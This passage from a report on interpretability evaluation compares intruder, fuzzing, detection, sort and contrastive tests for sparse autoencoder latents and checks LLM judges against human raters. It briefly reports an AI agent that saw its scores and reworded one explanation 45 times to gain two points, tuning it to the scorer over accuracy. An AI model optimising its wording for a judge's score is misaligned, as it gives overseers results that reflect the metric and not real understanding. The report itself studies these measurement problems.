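Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the examples came from the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored over 80%, and one in seven scored under 30%. Most latents had only 10 to 20 trials, so a single latent's score could easily be off by 25 percentage points.

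The task doesn't require raters to explain a latent, so a latent can pass if they recognise its pattern but can't put it into words. A researcher who wants a new SAE to win also can't score answers generously, although they might try harder on its latents if they knew which latents came from it.

But a latent with two meanings, such as item 217, can pass. Because all four examples come from the same decile, the rater would nearly always see four deadlines or four ordinary uses of "by", and would spot the intruder either way. Paulo and Belrose also tried a version that could catch this, in which all five texts activate the latent but one comes from a different decile. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, picked out a text from the lowest decile among four from the highest 51% of the time, so many latents look different at the two ends of their range. Neither version would expose item 218, because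 neither tests texts that fit the explanation but don't activate the latent.

A test can also contain clues that make the right answer easy to find for the wrong reason. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents. In the reconstructed tests, texts that did not activate the latent had 3.6 marked tokens on average, while texts that did had 1.9. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the inactive texts, reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. One of these models did just as well after Chen removed the clue, so it probably had not relied on it. Human raters might rely on such clues because they remember earlier trials. In intruder detection, they could learn to look for oddly placed highlights instead of reading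 the texts.

The order of the texts also matters. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tested latents from a protein model, a language model found the intruder 28% of the time when it came first in the list and 40% when it came last. Organisers should put the intruder in each position equally often for every method.

### Anthropic's sort and contrastive tests

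Anthropic's interpretability team wanted a measure of this kind because new SAE designs were improving faster than anyone could judge their latents. The designs balanced sparsity and reconstruction better, but perhaps only because they optimised sparsity more directly. In *Circuits Updates* (August 2024), the team wrote that "the lack of any systematic way to evaluate" interpretability left them unsure whether the designs were really better. They built two tests with Claude, Anthropic's language model, as the judge. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

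In the contrastive test, Claude receives a concept, such as sarcasm or planned obsolescence, and writes one sentence that involves it and another that is as similar as possible without it. If a latent is active on only one of the two, Claude studies the latent's activating examples and predicts which sentence activated it. The team had often seen this kind of prediction fail, as when a "flower" latent responded to a description of one flower but not another.

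In the sort test, Claude sees the strongest examples of two latents, then a new example, and decides which of the two the new example is more likely to activate. This checks whether the strongest examples predict the others. It can also show whether anyone can tell the meanings of two closely related latents apart. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of neurons and transcoder latents used this type of test.

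Item 217 could pass both the contrastive test and the sort test. If it is active on "Send it by Friday" and weakly active on "Send it by courier", the contrastive test would not use that pair. In the sort test, Claude could match the umbrella sentence to item 217 simply because the other latent was about musical notes.

The team used Claude 3 Haiku as the judge to compare six SAE designs. The newer designs beat the standard one, but the tests probably could not detect the small differences among them. Earlier experiments had convinced the team that lower training loss meant better latents, so they kept the measures that improved when the loss improved. Those measures therefore can't provide independent evidence for that belief.

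### When experts score worse than machines

In a 2026 experiment, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared explanations of 27 latents written by a group of interpretability researchers, an AI agent, and Delphi, a standard program for automated interpretability. The researchers could test their own prompts and amplify a latent to see how the model's output changed, and the agent had similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 then used each explanation to predict activations.

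| Source of the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| AI agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts had the best average on only one latent, but individual cases make it doubtful that they understood the latents less well than the programs did. For one latent, Delphi wrote "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The expert listed "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Any text that fits Delphi's explanation also fits the expert's, and few random texts contain the other two phrases, so the expert's score was probably lower because Claude Haiku applied the longer description badly.

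The expert wrote that another latent predicts a next word related to applications. This explanation scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input text scored 85.5%. If the expert was right, the explanation would help someone who wants to know how the latent affects the model, but it would help little in guessing which sentences activate it.

The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. The embedding test replaces the judge with a measure of how similar the explanation is to the texts, and the experts were less than two points behind on it. That test may just be too coarse to separate good explanations from bad ones.

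The experts' wording alone probably does not explain the gap in detection scores. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased explanations, detection scores for individual latents stayed fairly stable, with intraclass correlations of 0.82 and 0.93 for their two models. Fuzzing scores were much less stable, at 0.24 and 0.27, so the experts' phrasing may have hurt them more there. The scoring seems biased towards short descriptions of the most obvious input pattern, which Delphi tends to write. The agent could see its scores and drifted towards the same style. In one case it made 45 attempts at rewording an explanation to gain two percentage points.

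None of this proves that the experts understood the latents better. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the experts' explanations superior by their own five criteria, which included covering edge cases and stating effects on the output. The natural follow-up is to show all the explanations, without their sources, to people who have never seen the latents and ask them to make the predictions. If the experts' explanations led to better predictions than the others when people read them, but worse ones when Claude Haiku did, the scoring would be at fault.

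### Checking an automated judge against people

Many 2026 papers use human raters only to check that a language model can replace them. Jin and colleagues did this for C2R, a training penalty that discourages an SAE from spreading one concept over several latents. Their judge was GPT-5-mini. Three annotators each made 450 predictions by explaining 30 latents, using 15 activating examples per latent, and then predicting which of 15 new texts would activate each one.

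The annotators' predictions matched GPT-5-mini's in all but about 12 of 450 cases (97.3%). The correlation between the annotators' and GPT-5-mini's scores for the latents was lower, averaging 0.74 and ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators. This can happen because most latents score close to the maximum and each prediction accounts for nearly 7 percentage points of a latent's score, so one or two disagreements can change its rank.

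The check establishes that GPT-5-mini can stand in for a person on this task, with latents like these. It does not show that the explanations are right, because people and models who read the same 15 examples can make the same mistake. Nor does it show that the judge is fair to each method. If J is the judge's average score for a method, H the average that people would get, and b the difference between them, then

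$$J_A - J_B = (H_A - H_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

With disagreement at 2.7% for each method, each b could be as large as 2.7 percentage points. If the two had opposite signs, the judge's gap between the methods would be off by 5.4 points. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, C2R scored 92.4%, its closest rival 92.1% and a standard TopK SAE 87.6%, so even the 4.8-point gap between C2R and TopK is smaller than the worst-case error. An error that large is unlikely, but one pooled agreement figure can't rule it out. Jin and colleagues conclude only that C2R does not make latents harder to interpret.

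A blind comparison directly measures the gap between methods in human ratings, so the organisers can compare it with the gap in the judge's ratings. But it needs many more ratings than checking the judge does. With 15 latents from each method, a team can learn that a judge is roughly right, but not which of two good SAEs is better.

An agreement figure also applies only to the question people answered. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports agreement between people and language models as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.86 for whether an answer was correct, 0.75 for the quality of a description, and 0.48 for whether a plan to test the explanation was sound. Paulo and Belrose found a similar spread between tasks. Human intruder scores correlated at 0.84 with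 Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same task, but at only 0.69 with automated fuzzing and 0.50 with automated detection.

*RouterInterp* (2026) explains how some language models choose which of their specialised parts to use. Two people and a language model labelled each example in the study. The people agreed with the model about as often as they agreed with each other, but a study this small could miss a real difference.

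### Why keep asking people

Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard and accept language models as judges only to the extent that they agree with people. One reason is that people are the intended users of the explanations. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a system in which experts in other fields question a model, receive explanations in terms they know and order corrections. An explanation that only another language model can apply would be useless to them. Paulo and Belrose saw no sign of this problem in their data. People mostly scored higher than Claude, which suggests that Claude was not relying on patterns too complicated for people to see.

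People can also report problems that a fixed task doesn't record. Parkhamchuk and Payne read Delphi's explanations of 50 latents and found problems with 19. Seven described the input when the latent seemed to be mainly about the next word. One described a latent as "short substrings" when it responded to tokens ending in "u", and another used 89 words for a pattern that a person described in 14. Some of these problems would lower a detection score without showing why, and others could raise it.

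Human raters would notice more if they could experiment as well as read. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* suggests that some latents seem uninterpretable because studies ask for an explanation in one attempt, with no chance to test it. The paper uses an AI agent that tests and revises its explanations, but a rating screen could let people do the same by including a box where they type new sentences and see whether the latent responds. A rater who tried "a sonata in E major" on item 218 would discover the gap at once. The box would need the same precautions against unblinding as the rest of the display.
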